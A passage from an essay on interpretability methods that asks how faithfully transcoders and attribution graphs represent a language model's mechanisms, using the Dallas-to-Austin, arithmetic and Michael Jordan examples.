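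Something similar may happen in real language models. On the text "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders gave a path of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph was easier to read, but it left out an interaction present in the longer one, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this interaction occurs in the original network, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

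This bias affects the two routes in the Dallas graph differently. A transcoder that tends to merge steps is unlikely to have added the Texas step, but it might produce the shortcut from Dallas to Austin even if Haiku doesn't use that shortcut.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives more evidence of unfaithfulness. In 13 published transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski identified features that closely match a single MLP neuron in what they read and what they write. In later layers, these features often made up about half or more of all feature activations. They tended to recur when researchers retrained the transcoder from a different starting point, and they responded to small changes much as the MLP did. The remaining features varied between training runs and didn't match the MLP's responses, though many were easy to interpret.

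Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the most active neurons, with one learned correction to each MLP's output. These models reconstructed the activations less accurately than transcoders but came closer to the original model's predictions, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on behaviour. Transcoders were much better at finding narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the selected transcoder feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly. Neurons did this for almost none of the phrases. A feature like this may help describe a text even if no single part of the MLP corresponds to it.

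### What interventions settle

An attribution graph contains many claims, and one set of interventions doesn't move them all equally far up the scale. For the Dallas prompt, their positions are roughly as follows.

| Claim | Status after the interventions |
|---|---|
| Haiku uses the state in reaching "Austin" | How-actually, for this prompt |
| Haiku handles the state and the request for a capital largely separately | How-actually, for groups of features |
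| Single features influence each other as strongly as the edges show | How-plausibly, since such predictions are often right over short distances |
| Haiku also uses a direct route from Dallas to Austin | How-possibly |
| Attention heads bring the relevant information to the last position because of certain features there | Not in the original graph |
| Error terms carry some further step | Not in the graph |

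The first two claims are coarse, because the researchers changed whole groups of features and mostly looked at the direction of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues' test of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 allows a finer prediction. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku's output changed from 95 to 98, apparently because it added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the output was 91. The experiment is evidence that Haiku computes the last digit by a separate route, but it doesn't confirm how that route works.

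Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward through the graph ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused the request, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan has to mention that the "can't answer" features are off. Researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Those features stayed on for the second prompt.

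### Whether idealization excuses the difference

Defenders of replacement models can reply that all mechanistic models idealize. Physiologists draw a typical heart that matches no actual heart exactly, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs as simplifications that supply hypotheses. A perfect copy of Haiku would be as hard to understand as Haiku itself, so demanding one would defeat the purpose of a replacement model.

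This reply is right about simplification in general, but whether an idealization is acceptable depends on what we want to explain. A standard model of gases treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. That is false, but it hardly matters for explaining why a thin gas expands when heated. The same model can't explain why a gas condenses into a liquid, because condensation depends on the attraction the model leaves out.

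By this standard, fixing the attention patterns is a reasonable idealization for the Dallas prompt if the question is how Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas. It is a bad one for the Aunt Sally example, where the question is why Haiku attends to "Sally". Hodgkin and Huxley likewise held the voltage of the nerve fibre fixed while they measured its currents. But they then used their equations to predict correctly what would happen when the voltage was free to change. The nearest equivalent in circuit tracing is to run the full replacement model with attention working normally and no error terms. On the harder tokens, this gives the same answer as the original model only about half the time.

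Error terms mark what the researchers haven't explained, so they are not really idealizations, and a graph that includes them is incomplete but not false. Olah's memorizing feature is different because it misrepresents what the transcoder was supposed to help explain, namely which inputs produce which outputs. Merging several steps into one is also harmless if someone wants to know which words in a prompt mattered, but not if they want to know whether the model reasons in steps.

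Olah separates worries about faithfulness from worries about simplicity. A transcoder that uses more features than necessary to describe the right mechanism makes the mechanism harder to understand, but what researchers learn is still true. Better labels and tidier graphs won't fix a transcoder that describes a different mechanism. One safeguard is to build graphs from units found by different methods, as Wimsatt's robustness criterion recommends. If a Texas step appeared in graphs made from Haiku's own neurons as well as in those made from transcoder features, it would be harder to dismiss as an artifact of the transcoder's training.
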